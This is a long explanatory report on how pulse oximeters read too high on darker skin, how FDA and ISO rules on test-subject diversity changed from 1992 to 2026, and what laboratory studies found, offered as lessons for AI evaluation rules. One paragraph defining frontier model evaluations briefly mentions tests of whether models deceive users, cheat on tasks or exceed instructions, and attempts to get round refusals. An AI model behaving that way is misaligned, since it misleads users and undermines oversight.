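# Test-subject diversity rules for pulse oximeters and their lessons for AI evaluation requirements

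## What a pulse oximeter measures, how it is approved, and what a coverage requirement is

A pulse oximeter is a small optical device, usually clipped to a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through the skin. Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, first presented the method in Osaka in 1974 (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024, *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*). Hospitals now use oximeters routinely on surgical patients, and cheap versions came into home use during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many oximeters read too high on people with darker skin. Regulators cleared them for decades without catching this, even though they had testing rules that mentioned skin colour for part of that time.

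Oxygen travels through the body on haemoglobin, the protein that makes blood red. Doctors want to know the arterial oxygen saturation, SaO2, which is the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen:

SaO2 = oxygenated haemoglobin ÷ (oxygenated + deoxygenated haemoglobin)

A laboratory instrument called a CO-oximeter measures SaO2 in a sample of arterial blood, which is drawn with a needle and gives the value for a single moment. A pulse oximeter estimates SaO2 continuously and painlessly, but its estimate, called SpO2, can be wrong.

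### From light to a percentage

The clip holds two light-emitting diodes (LEDs), one red at about 660 nanometres (nm) and one infrared at about 940 nm, with a detector on the far side of the finger. Haemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs more infrared light and less red light than haemoglobin without it. The balance of red and infrared light at the detector therefore depends on oxygen saturation, but also on skin, bone, venous blood and the thickness of the finger.

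The pulse separates the arterial blood from all the rest. With each heartbeat a little more arterial blood enters the fingertip and the detected light dips, then recovers. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, put this pulsing part at only 2–5% of the total absorption. For each colour the device divides the size of the dip (AC, borrowed from "alternating current") by the average light level (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared one. Engineers call the outcome the ratio of ratios, R:

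R = (AC660 ÷ DC660) ÷ (AC940 ÷ DC940)

Dividing each dip by its average cancels anything that dims the light by a constant proportion. Suppose the red light at the detector averages 50 units and dips by 0.5, while the infrared averages 100 and dips by 2. Then R is 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5. If a layer over the skin blocks half the red light, the red average falls to 25 and the dip to 0.25. Their ratio is still 0.01, so R is still 0.5. By this reasoning, skin colour should not affect R.

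R is not yet a saturation. In principle one can derive the saturation from the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light lost in a material to how strongly the material absorbs, how concentrated it is and how far the light travels. Al-Halawani and colleagues set out the derivation, and it ends in a formula with an awkward unknown: the ratio between the distances that red and infrared light travel inside the tissue. Light scatters in flesh, so its real path is longer than the finger is wide, and an ordinary clip does not measure it. Manufacturers assume that this ratio is the same in everyone, find the relation between R and SaO2 by experiment, and store it in the device as a look-up table. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, write it in its simplest form, a straight line:

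SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R

With illustrative values of 110 for C1 and 25 for C2, an R of 0.5 gives a reading of 97.5% and an R of 1.0 gives 85%. Each oximeter model has its own calibration curve, which is the same for every wearer.

The data for the calibration curve come from a controlled desaturation study. Healthy adults breathe gas with progressively less oxygen, so their blood oxygen saturation falls through a series of plateaus, typically between 100% and 70%. At each plateau, staff draw blood through an arterial catheter and record the oximeter's output at the same moment, which yields matched pairs of measurements. The same kind of study is also used to test the finished device's accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in its draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) that nobody take part in both the calibration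 and the accuracy test. Otherwise the device would be tested on people whose data were used to set its curve.

The choice of volunteers for calibration affects the readings the device will give, and the choice for the accuracy test affects which errors the test can reveal.

### What melanin does to the light

Melanin, the pigment in the outer layer of the skin, absorbs shorter wavelengths more strongly than longer ones. If it absorbed every wavelength in the beam equally, it would cancel out of R. The LEDs in oximeters each emit a band of wavelengths roughly 20 to 50 nm wide. Benner and colleagues explain how these two facts together raise the reading. Melanin removes more of the short-wavelength side of the red beam, so the light that gets through has a longer average wavelength. At longer red wavelengths, oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin differ less in how much they absorb, so R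 falls. Since a lower R means a higher SpO2, the reading rises. With the illustrative line above, a drop in R from 1.0 to 0.92 would raise the reading from 85% to 87% with no change in the blood.

This account has fairly good support. In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) simulated a finger as a slab of tissue with a melanin filter on each face. With ideal lasers, which emit a single wavelength, the calibration curve was the same at every level of melanin. With LEDs that had a linewidth of 50 nm, the curve changed with melanin. The error grew as melanin increased and as saturation fell, and low saturation is where a correct reading matters most. A linewidth of 50 nm is the upper end of the range for real oximeters, and the simulation shows that this mechanism can cause a bias, but it doesn't show how much of the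 error in devices on sale the mechanism explains. But Blaney and Fantini also cite an earlier experiment by Bierman and colleagues on 31 people, in which R depended on whether the light source was broad or narrow, and the effect was stronger in people with more melanin.

Other mechanisms have not been ruled out. Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou (2024), in *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions*, simulated photons passing through tissue and got different calibration curves for different skin tones, even though the model included no broad-band light. The 2026 simulation may contradict that result, or the two effects may add together. Blaney and Fantini lean towards the second reading, though they note that the earlier model counted venous blood as part of the pulse. Melanin also weakens the signal, which makes readings noisier, and using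 a laser would not fix that. Poor blood flow to the fingers can also distort a reading, so skin is not the only possible reason a device performs differently in two groups of patients.

What a rule on test subjects can achieve depends on the cause of the error. If broad-band light is the main cause, recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers for calibration would only move the error. Benner and colleagues point out that an oximeter calibrated mostly on dark skin would read too low on light skin. Testing accuracy on a more varied group would reveal the problem, but removing it would take different hardware or a correction for each person's skin tone.

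### Bias, Arms and the errors that matter

Every pair from a desaturation study gives one error, SpO2 minus SaO2. Bias is the average of these errors, and a positive bias means that the device reads too high. For most of the period in question, however, the pass mark for oximeters was a different number, the accuracy root mean square or Arms. One squares each error, averages the squares over all n pairs and takes the square root:

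Arms = √[ Σ (SpO2 − SaO2)² ÷ n ]

Squaring removes the sign, so readings that are too high and readings that are too low cannot offset each other. Arms also combines the average error (bias) and the spread of the errors (standard deviation, or SD) into one number, approximately √(bias² + SD²). An oximeter that reads 2 points too high on average with a spread of 2 has an Arms of 2.8%, and so does an oximeter with no bias and a spread of 2.8.

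The limits are looser than a newcomer might expect. Guidance from the American regulator, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), lists a typical Arms of 3.0% or less for ordinary clip and wrap sensors and 3.5% or less for ear clips and sensors that use reflected light. According to FDA's *Review of Pulse Oximeters and Factors that can Impact their Accuracy* (2022), an Arms of 3% means that a reading has roughly a 68% chance of being within 3 points of the true value, so nearly a third of readings would be further off.

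Differential bias is the difference in bias between groups, here between people with different skin tones. Occult hypoxaemia is dangerously low SaO2 despite an acceptable SpO2 reading. Benner and colleagues define it as an SaO2 below 88% with an SpO2 of 92% or more, and other studies use slightly different cut-offs. A patient with occult hypoxaemia may go untreated because the reading looks acceptable.

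### Clearance, and what actually binds a manufacturer

In the United States, most medical oximeters reach the market through 510(k) clearance, the route for devices of low to moderate risk. The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. FDA says that safety and effectiveness underlie this comparison. Its *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* contrasts 510(k) clearance with premarket approval, in which the manufacturer of a high-risk device has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

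Predicates can include devices legally marketed before 28 May 1976, according to an archived FDA page, *Find a Predicate Device*. A device that was itself found equivalent to an earlier one can also be a predicate, so one comparison can rest on another. In 2013, FDA suggested that oximeter manufacturers compare the new device with its predicate in a table. The example table has rows for patient age group, site on the body, performance, safety specifications and features such as alarms, but no row for skin tone. A new clinical study may be unnecessary if a change does not affect the optics or signal processing. Oximeters for sport or general wellness mostly do not go through this review.

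Statutes and regulations require a manufacturer to submit a new medical oximeter for review before selling it, and to file again after a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

Agency guidance is weaker. The 2013 document defines "should" as "suggested or recommended, but not required", and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Guidance still influences manufacturers because it describes what FDA expects to see in a submission, and a firm that departs from it can expect to have to explain why.

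Technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, wrote the international standard for pulse oximeters, whose third edition is ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026). In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but the requirements apply to those who choose to claim conformity. FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) states that using a standard is not mandatory unless a regulation incorporates it. FDA can "recognise" a particular edition, which lets a manufacturer declare that its device conforms and submit less supporting data. A false declaration is illegal. Hospitals can also press manufacturers to conform by writing a standard into their purchasing terms.

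Specialists overlook these differences too. Benner and colleagues describe the make-up of the calibration group as an FDA requirement, and so do Blaney and Fantini. The 2013 text only recommends a minimum of two darkly pigmented subjects or 15% of the group, whichever is larger, and this minimum applies to the accuracy test rather than to calibration.

### The five parts of a coverage requirement

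A coverage requirement is a rule that a product must be tested on named groups or under named conditions before sale or release. It involves five separate choices, and FDA's 2025 draft has examples of the first three.

1. **Which groups the test includes.** FDA uses the Monk Skin Tone scale (MST), a ten-shade chart for judging skin tone by eye, and divides it into shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10.
2. **How many people come from each group.** The draft recommends 150 or more participants, with at least a quarter of them in each of those bands. At the minimum size that means 38 people per band.
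3. **How the tester decides who belongs.** Staff compare the forehead with the chart and also take an instrument reading, from which they calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), where lower values mean darker skin. At least half of the darkest band should have an ITA of −50° or below.
4. **Whether the maker reports group results.** A study can recruit widely and still publish only a pooled score, one figure for all the subjects together.
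5. **What permitted gap counts as failure.** A rule might say, for example, that bias in the darkest and lightest bands may differ by no more than two percentage points. Without such a number, a reviewer who sees a gap has to decide case by case whether it matters.

A rule can settle some of these and leave the rest open, as the 2013 recommendation did when it loosely settled only the first two. A weakness in one part of a rule can also undermine another. If the rule does not say how to measure skin tone, a laboratory can count people of medium tone as "dark" and still appear to meet the required number. If the group is very small, a permitted gap means little, because the result may depend on which two volunteers were tested.

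### What a frontier model evaluation is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier model evaluation is a set of tests that the developer or an outside body runs on it, usually around release. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as solving mathematical problems, repairing software or giving significant help to someone building a weapon. Safeguard tests measure whether refusals and filters hold when people try to get round them, for instance by rewording or translating a forbidden request. Behaviour tests measure whether the model tends to deceive the user, cheat on a task or exceed its instructions when it has a choice. Developers publish the results of tests done at release in a document called a system card. These evaluations mostly use prompts and tasks where an oximeter study uses volunteers. A coverage requirement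 for them would name languages, groups of users or conditions of use instead of skin tones.

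## The written rules on test subjects, 1992 to 2026

The two main sets of written rules for testing oximeters both date from 1992. ASTM, an American standards body, published the first edition of its oximeter standard that year, and FDA issued a general guidance document for manufacturers in September. The standard had new editions in 2000, 2005, 2011 and 2017 and moved from ASTM to ISO during that period, according to FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), a background paper for one of the agency's advisory panels. FDA did not replace its own guidance for more than twenty years. It published a draft replacement in July 2007 and finalised it in March 2013.

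Most of the change has come since 2020. In November 2023, FDA suggested a new test design in a discussion paper, *Approach for Improving the Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeter Devices*. It issued new draft guidance in January 2025, and ISO published the third edition of its standard in April 2026. The table compares these texts on the five parts of a coverage requirement.

| Text | Groups | Number of people | Measure of skin tone | Group results | Permitted gap |
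|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, 2013 | "Darkly pigmented" people within a range of skin colours | 10 or more; at least 2 or 15% darkly pigmented | None | None | None |
| ISO standard, 2017 edition | None | 10 by most accounts, no fixed number by FDA's | None | None | None |
| FDA discussion paper, 2023 | MST 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 | 24 or more; at least 25% per band and someone of every shade | MST on the forehead, ITA at the sensor | Bias by MST and by ITA | 3.5 points at SaO2 of 70–85%, 1.5 points above 85% |
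| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | MST 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 | 150 or more; at least 25% per band | MST and ITA on the forehead, ITA at the sensor | Bias by MST band and by ITA | Same gaps, but with statistical confidence |
| ISO standard, 2026 edition | People across the range of skin pigmentation | More than in 2017; exact number behind a paywall | Exact method behind a paywall | Differential bias | Behind a paywall |

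Rule texts are good evidence of what regulators asked manufacturers to show, but weaker evidence of what manufacturers did. Manufacturers can do more than regulators ask, or less where the text is only advice.

### Two "darkly pigmented" subjects

In 2013, FDA recommended testing an oximeter on 10 or more healthy people of varying age and sex, and collecting at least 200 matched pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 readings. The only sentence on skin colour set a minimum of two darkly pigmented subjects or 15% of the total, whichever was larger. In a study of up to 13 people, that minimum is two. A manufacturer who tested ten people could therefore get roughly 40 of its 200 pairs from just two dark-skinned volunteers. If one of them had cold fingers or an unusually thick finger, nobody could separate the effect of that from the effect of skin colour.

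FDA took the 15% figure from US census data on race, not from measurements of how skin tones are distributed. People in one census category vary widely in skin tone, so the figure has no clear relation to how much light the skin absorbs. A sample that mirrors the population is also better suited to estimating a device's average performance than to comparing two groups, because a comparison needs enough people in each group, however small its share of the population.

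The guidance had no definition of "darkly pigmented", no colour chart and no instruction on which part of the body to look at. Manufacturers could therefore decide for themselves who counted, and those that reported skin tone used various scales and labels.

FDA did ask manufacturers for detailed data, including a listing of every pair of readings, plots of the errors for each subject and for everyone together, the mean bias, and the variance between and within subjects. A reviewer could have picked out the dark-skinned volunteers in the listing if the manufacturer had identified them. But the guidance did not request separate results by skin tone or set a maximum acceptable difference. FDA also invited manufacturers to explain any noticeable outliers and why they raised no concern about accuracy. If a study had only two dark-skinned subjects and the device read high on both, those errors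 could be mistaken for outliers.

Ten years later, FDA acknowledged in a discussion paper that the 2013 guidance had not recommended studies with enough statistical power to detect a difference between demographic groups.

Another provision let one study support many products. A company that built a monitor around another firm's cleared oximeter could submit the earlier clearance numbers and a bench test of the electronic connection "in lieu of accuracy studies". This was sensible if the original study was good, since the optics were the same. But any problem the original study had missed would also go undetected in every monitor that used the component.

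The 1992 and 2013 documents were only advice, so neither could oblige a manufacturer to recruit anybody. FDA later described its position more firmly, writing in its 2024 background paper that it "has required clinical data" from participants with different skin pigmentation. Its reviewers may have insisted on such data before clearing a device, and a company that wanted a quick decision had good reason to supply it. But the written guidance was still a recommendation that allowed alternatives, and for decades no American text required skin-tone coverage.

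### The ISO standard before 2026

Published accounts of the 2017 edition of the standard contradict one another. FDA reported that it did not specify the number of test subjects or their demographics. According to *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of the devices that England's National Health Service lent to Covid patients at home, it required observations from only 10 people and had no requirement on skin tone. *The Use of Wearable Pulse Oximeters in the Prompt Detection of Hypoxemia* also gives a figure of 10 people, with at least 200 data points. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports that the 2017 edition required at least two darkly pigmented people out of ten.

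The last of these is probably a mix-up, because two in ten is the figure in FDA's 2013 guidance, which the laser study cites alongside the ISO standard. The disagreement over the number ten may arise because FDA describes the standard's test on volunteers as a "recommended clinical protocol". A researcher planning a study can take a number in a recommended protocol as a requirement, while a regulator may not. The evidence better supports the reading that the 2017 edition did not address skin tone.

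The ISO standard also set a looser accuracy limit than FDA did, allowing an Arms of up to 4%, while FDA's typical figure for a finger clip was 3%. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* adds that the British regulator does not approve medical devices directly, and that it expects compliance with the ISO standard but does not require it. A manufacturer could therefore comply fully with the standard and sell an oximeter in Britain without ever testing it on a dark-skinned person.

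### From the 2021 warning to a proposal for 24 people

In December 2020 a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that occult hypoxaemia was more common in Black patients than in White ones. FDA responded on 19 February 2021 with a safety communication, a public warning to patients and health workers. According to its later summary of the warning, FDA listed skin pigmentation as one factor that can affect a reading, along with poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, smoking and nail polish, and added that in many cases the inaccuracy might be small and not clinically meaningful.

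The warning also gave the usual accuracy figures, by which about 95% of readings fall within 4 to 6 points of the blood value. These figures are pooled across test subjects, so dark-skinned patients could not learn from them how far off the device was likely to be for patients like them. The warning also did not change what manufacturers had to do, because the 2013 recommendations on test subjects stayed the same.

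FDA then took the question to its Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel, a committee of outside experts whose advice is not binding. On 1 November 2022 the panel concluded that the evidence showed pulse oximeters performed worse in patients with dark skin, and that this put them at greater risk. It thought that other factors, such as weak blood flow and perhaps finger width, explained part of the difference. The panel mainly asked for a standard way to assess skin pigmentation and a lower limit for Arms.

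The discussion paper of November 2023 was the first of these FDA texts to specify all five parts of a coverage requirement. FDA suggested at least 24 participants and 480 data pairs. In its example, six people were in the lightest band of the Monk scale, nine in the middle band and nine in the darkest, with at least one person for each of the ten shades. Studies would use forehead colour for recruitment, because it varies a great deal between people. They would use an instrument reading at the sensor for the analysis, because the light passes through the finger, which can be much paler than the face.

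The paper also allowed some difference between skin tones. FDA would regard a device as performing equally well across them if the estimated difference in bias stayed below 1.5 points when SaO2 was above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it was between 70% and 85%. The agency justified these limits by the current state of the technology rather than deriving them from the size of error that leads doctors to make a wrong decision.

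FDA's proposal in the paper to estimate the gap at the midpoint of each range is open to criticism. For the upper range, the midpoint is an SaO2 of 92.5%. If the skin-tone error grows as saturation falls, as it did in the simulations in the previous section, the gap will be larger at 87%, which is close to where a doctor has to decide whether to give oxygen.

The panel met again on 2 February 2024 and, according to FDA, generally agreed with the approach. The agency also wanted manufacturers to record race and ethnicity, because nobody yet knew whether oximeters perform differently on people of different races whose fingers have the same pigmentation.

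### The January 2025 draft

The number of participants rose from 24 in the 2023 discussion paper to 150 in the 2025 draft guidance, and the number of data pairs rose from 480 to 3,000. The allowed gaps stayed the same. The numbers rose mainly because FDA changed what counts as passing. Under the discussion paper, a device would pass if the *estimated* gap was below the limit. In the draft guidance, FDA recommended that the manufacturer show with statistical significance that the gap is below the limit, for instance by showing that the whole 95% confidence interval falls within it.

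A simplified calculation shows how much difference that makes. Suppose that each volunteer has his or her own average error, and that within a band these personal averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an illustrative value). The margin of uncertainty around the difference between two bands of n₁ and n₂ people is then about

margin = 1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With six people in one band and nine in another, the margin is 1.55 points. A device with an observed gap of zero would fail the 1.5-point test, because the interval would run from −1.55 to +1.55. With 50 people in each band, the margin shrinks to 0.59 points, and a device with an observed gap of up to 0.9 points could pass. The FDA recommends 150 people so that a study of a device that deserves to pass has at least an 80% chance of meeting each criterion.

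The panel's request for a lower Arms limit was partly met. The limit for finger clips is still 3%, but the upper end of the confidence interval must now be below that, and ear clips and reflectance sensors are no longer allowed 3.5%.

The draft is also much more exact about who counts as dark-skinned, though it leaves a gap of its own. To see where the −50° threshold for half of the darkest band falls on the Monk chart, one needs the formula for ITA:

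ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) ÷ b*] × 180/π

where L* is the lightness of the colour, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* its position between blue and yellow. FDA prints both values for every shade on the Monk chart. Shade 7 works out at about −20°, shade 8 at −55°, shade 9 at −78° and shade 10 at −84°. The threshold therefore falls between shades 7 and 8. It would expose a laboratory that filled the darkest band with people of medium tone, at least if they made up more than half of it. But a study could meet it with nobody darker than shade 8. The 2023 proposal would have prevented this by having at least one person of every shade, and the corresponding list in the 2025 draft has no such condition.

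Some of the less prominent provisions close off ways of flattering a result:

- Each skin-tone band should be at least 40% male and at least 40% female. Otherwise a difference in finger size between men and women could pass for a difference in skin, or cancel one out.
- The analysis should include everyone who enrolled and every data pair, even incomplete ones. In 2013 a manufacturer could leave points out if it gave a rationale.
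- The manufacturer should report what share of each band tolerated the full drop in oxygen. If dark-skinned volunteers stopped early, the study would have little data on them at low saturation, where the error is largest.
- The table comparing a new device with its predicate gains a row for performance across skin tones.

A manufacturer whose device meets the criteria could print a prominent statement on the package that the oximeter performs comparably across a wide variety of skin tones. FDA also intends to keep a public list of these devices on its website. It recommends that manufacturers of oximeters already on sale collect the same data. For those older devices, the label and the list may matter more than the test, because hospitals could use them to decide what to buy, even though manufacturers don't have to run the study.

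The rules have broadened the range of skin tones tested much more than the range of conditions of use. The main study still uses healthy adults in a laboratory. For devices sold for use on patients with weak blood flow, FDA suggests a bench test with a functional tester, a machine that feeds the oximeter an artificial pulse. But in the same draft it repeats ISO's caution that functional testers are not suitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy. A device could therefore earn the new label without a single reading from a dark-skinned patient with weak blood flow, the combination a hospital would most want to know about. This omission is significant because the 2022 panel had named weak blood flow as a likely part of the problem.

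### Cost, access and the size of the gap

The draft sets the numbers of people and data pairs at fifteen times their 2013 levels. Every extra volunteer means another invasive desaturation session, so the cost of a study rises steeply, and a fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one. One objection is that if makers of cheap oximeters give up or raise their prices, some clinics in poorer countries will have no oximeter at all, and a patient whose oxygen nobody measures is worse off than one whose reading is two points too high.

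There are several replies to this objection. The draft lets manufacturers test similar sensors as a group, and it keeps the possible exemption for changes that don't affect the optics or signal processing. A company that is unsure how variable its device is can use an adaptive design, which adjusts the number of participants as data come in. FDA is willing to consider data from ordinary hospital use for devices it has already cleared. The draft would also apply only to devices for the American market, although it would affect health ministries and charities that treat FDA clearance as a mark of quality. Many of the countries where access is a worry have mostly dark-skinned populations, so a cheap device that reads too high on dark skin does the most damage there. These replies considerably weaken the objection for established designs, but they do little to weaken it for a small firm with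 a new optical design, which would have to pay for the whole study.

The permitted gap has drawn criticism from both directions. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* welcomes the draft as a partial solution but expresses reservations about the 1.5-point limit. If two patients both had a true saturation of 88%, a device could read 89.2% on the light-skinned patient and 90.6% on the dark-skinned one. That 1.4-point gap is within the limit, but a hospital that gives oxygen below 90% would give it only to the light-skinned patient.

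*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters on groups of about 24 people. Because only one device met the criteria expected from FDA, the paper calls for refining the group sizes and the differential bias criteria. More devices passed when the groups were larger, so some of the failures came from the small number of volunteers and don't necessarily mean that the device was poor.

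Both criticisms can be right, because a limit based on what current technology can achieve may differ from one based on what patients need. FDA openly chose the first basis. ISO's standard similarly covers requirements "achievable within the limits of existing technology", according to its introduction. Such a limit is useful for weeding out the worst devices, but a doctor who reads "performs comparably" on a device's label might wrongly conclude that skin tone no longer matters.

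### The ISO standard of April 2026

According to ISO's record of the draft, voting on the final draft of the new edition ran from 22 December 2025 to 16 February 2026. ISO published the standard on 10 April 2026. The foreword lists the main changes. The accuracy study needs more participants and more diversity among them, so that people across the range of skin pigmentation contribute equally. The maximum Arms is lower. Manufacturers must determine differential bias and disclose more about their results.

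ISO defines differential bias as a measure of how much each participant's mean bias depends on some factor. Testers calculate each participant's average error and then check whether it changes with skin pigmentation. The unit of analysis is the person, so 20 readings from one finger no longer count as 20 people. The standard also includes a group comparison for the first time, whereas the 2017 edition relied on a single pooled score.

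The new edition puts the method for the volunteer study in a normative annex, so following it is mandatory. The old edition was ambiguous about whether its figure of ten people was a requirement.

The exact numbers are behind a paywall, since ISO's free sample ends in the definitions. The 2025 draft required at least 24 participants, including six or more from the three darkest Monk shades and six or more from the lightest categories, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. The list of figures in the final draft includes a graph of the chance that a finger clip will show an Arms of 3.0 or less, which suggests that the limit has fallen from 4% to 3%. These numbers may have changed in the published edition. The permitted gap is also uncertain. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* applied a differential bias criterion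 expected from ISO, and 21 of its 34 devices met both that criterion and the Arms limit. But the published foreword mentions only a requirement to determine the differential bias, which is weaker than a limit on it.

If the ISO minimum is still 24 volunteers, it is far below the 150 that FDA recommends in its draft.

National standards bodies are adopting the new edition. Slovenia's, for example, adopted the European version on 1 June 2026 in place of the 2019 edition. In the United States, the new edition's practical effect depends on whether FDA recognises it. FDA recognised the 2017 edition, and its 2025 draft guidance, which came out before the new standard, refers manufacturers to Annex EE of that edition for the study method. In the 2026 edition, the method is in Annex DD, and Annex EE covers simulators and functional testers. FDA will have to revise at least these references for its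 final guidance to match the current standard.

Finalising the draft may take a while. In October 2026 it was only a second-tier priority among the guidance documents FDA planned for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. Until the agency finishes it, the 2013 American recommendation of two darkly pigmented subjects remains in force.

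## Laboratory studies on volunteers and studies of patients

Researchers have measured the effect of skin tone on oximeter readings in two main ways. Some put healthy volunteers through controlled desaturation, the procedure that manufacturers also use, and others compare oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. In the laboratory, researchers control the oxygen level and the timing of each blood sample, but the volunteers have healthy hearts, lungs and blood vessels. Hospital studies cover the people whose treatment depends on the reading, but researchers often know little about those patients' skin and cannot choose their oxygen levels.

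Most studies of both kinds have found higher readings on darker skin. Their results vary on how large the difference is and how many devices show it.

### Early evidence at low saturation

Bickler and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, tested three finger oximeters on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin. Staff held each saturation level for two to three minutes so that the blood and the reading could settle. When SaO2 was between 60% and 70%, the devices read too high by an average of 3.56 points on dark skin and 0.37 points on light skin. The gap differed by make, from 2.35 points for the Nonin to 4.30 for the Nellcor.

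Readings on dark skin were shifted upwards relative to those on light skin, but were no more scattered. The shift grew roughly in proportion to the fall in oxygen saturation. The gap was statistically significant across the whole range for the Nellcor, below 90% for the Novametrix, and only below 70% for the Nonin. A standard accuracy study goes no lower than 70%, so it might have missed the gap in this Nonin model even with equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned volunteers.

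EMCrit, a website on critical care medicine, praises the rigour of the experiment but points out that most of the volunteers were men and none had a medium skin tone. The same research group addressed both limitations two years later in *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (Feiner et al., 2007), which tested 19 men and 17 women with a range of skin tones. Dark skin again raised the readings at low saturation, and two instruments could differ by as much as 10 points on dark-skinned volunteers.

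The type of sensor also affected accuracy. At saturations of 70–80%, one Masimo oximeter read an average of 2.61 points too high across all volunteers with a clip and 1.58 points too low with an adhesive sensor. That difference is about as large as the biggest skin-tone gap in the 2005 experiment. A result for one oximeter therefore holds only for the sensor tested with it.

Both papers came out before FDA finalised its 2013 guidance, so a lack of published evidence cannot explain why FDA asked for only two darkly pigmented volunteers. The errors may have looked harmless, though. If a patient's SaO2 is 65%, a nurse who sees a reading of 68.6% will still call for help. Near 90%, an error of one or two points can decide whether the patient gets oxygen, but the early studies found smaller gaps at that level.

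People with dark and light skin can also differ in finger size or blood flow, so a comparison between people cannot prove that pigment itself causes the error. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* tested the effect of pigment in live pigs. In pigmented skin, the absorption of red light changed less when the oxygen level changed, so the oximeter's output moved less than it should have. This fits the results from the volunteers, whose readings overstated their oxygen level by more as it fell. The experiment is better evidence for the cause of the error than for its size in a human finger.

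### Eleven fingertip oximeters

In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024) tested popular devices of the kind people buy online. Nine of the 11 cost less than $60. The 34 volunteers were non-smokers without heart or lung disease, and half of them were under 27. Five devices had an Arms above FDA's usual limit of 3%, and nine performed worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

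Four of the 11 had 510(k) clearance and reportedly also met the ISO standard. Two of these, a Nonin and a Masimo, had the lowest Arms of the 11, at 2.0% and 2.1%. The other two, from Contec and Biolight, had 4.3% and 4.5%, above even ISO's looser limit of 4%. The manufacturers may have tested under easier conditions, or the devices on sale may have differed from those in the original studies. The Contec also read 2 points too low on average, which is more likely to cause false alarms than missed illness.

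Leeb and colleagues also checked how reliably people can judge skin tone by eye. Many oximeter studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and was designed to record how easily skin burns and tans. Researchers often match a volunteer's face to a Fitzpatrick colour chart instead of asking about sunburn. Leeb and colleagues did the same, then measured the skin with an instrument, and found that chart matching often misclassified people into a dark category. If earlier researchers made the same mistake, their "dark" groups included people of medium tone, and their results probably understate the oximeters' error on the darkest skin.

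### Weak blood flow combined with dark skin

An oximeter has less signal to work with when little blood reaches the finger. Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues (2024), in *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry*, examined how this problem combines with skin tone. They used the perfusion index, which is the size of the infrared pulse as a percentage of the average infrared light:

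perfusion index = 100 × AC940 ÷ DC940

The researchers collected 9,763 pairs of oximeter readings and blood values from 146 healthy volunteers, using two hospital oximeters, a Nellcor and a Masimo. They counted anything below 1% as weak blood flow.

When blood flow was weak, the oximeters missed hypoxaemia 1.1% of the time on light skin, 8.2% on medium skin and 21.1% on dark skin. A miss was a reading of 92–96% while SaO2 was below 88%. On light skin, weak flow raised the readings but low oxygen did not. On medium and dark skin, the error grew as flow weakened and as oxygen fell.

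Dark skin and poor circulation together produced much larger errors than either factor alone would suggest. A coverage requirement that lists skin tone and blood flow as separate conditions would let a laboratory test only dark-skinned volunteers with good circulation and light-skinned volunteers with poor circulation. The laboratory could then find only modest errors in both groups. Gudelunas and colleagues think the combination probably explains the racial differences in hospital records. This is plausible because many intensive-care patients have poor circulation, but the reduced blood flow in a healthy volunteer is milder than in a patient in shock.

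Staff at Masimo, the American company that made one of the two devices, have published contrary results. Barker and Wilson (2023), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry: a laboratory study*, tested one of the company's current sensors on 39 Black and 36 White volunteers. It read 0.20 points too low on the Black volunteers and 0.05 too low on the White ones, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from usual. Sharma, Barker and colleagues (2024), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry: impact of low perfusion index*, then examined the 624 of 7,183 pairs that were taken when blood flow was weak. In these the sensor read 0.19 points too high on Black volunteers and 0.91 too high on White ones, and occult hypoxaemia never occurred.

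All these researchers work for Masimo, which paid for the second analysis, so the design deserves a close look. Staff warmed the volunteers' arms or torsos, which tends to improve circulation. Only 12 Black volunteers contributed any pairs with both weak flow and an SaO2 below 90%, the situation in dispute. Few volunteers had very dark skin. The middle half of the Black group scored 6 or 7 on a pigment scale, and the darkest person scored 9.

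Sharma and colleagues make three fair criticisms of the experiment by Gudelunas and colleagues. It used discontinued models, tested the Masimo on both the finger and the ear but the Nellcor only on the finger, and may have let light from one sensor leak into another. The first criticism is the weakest, because hospitals were still using both models.

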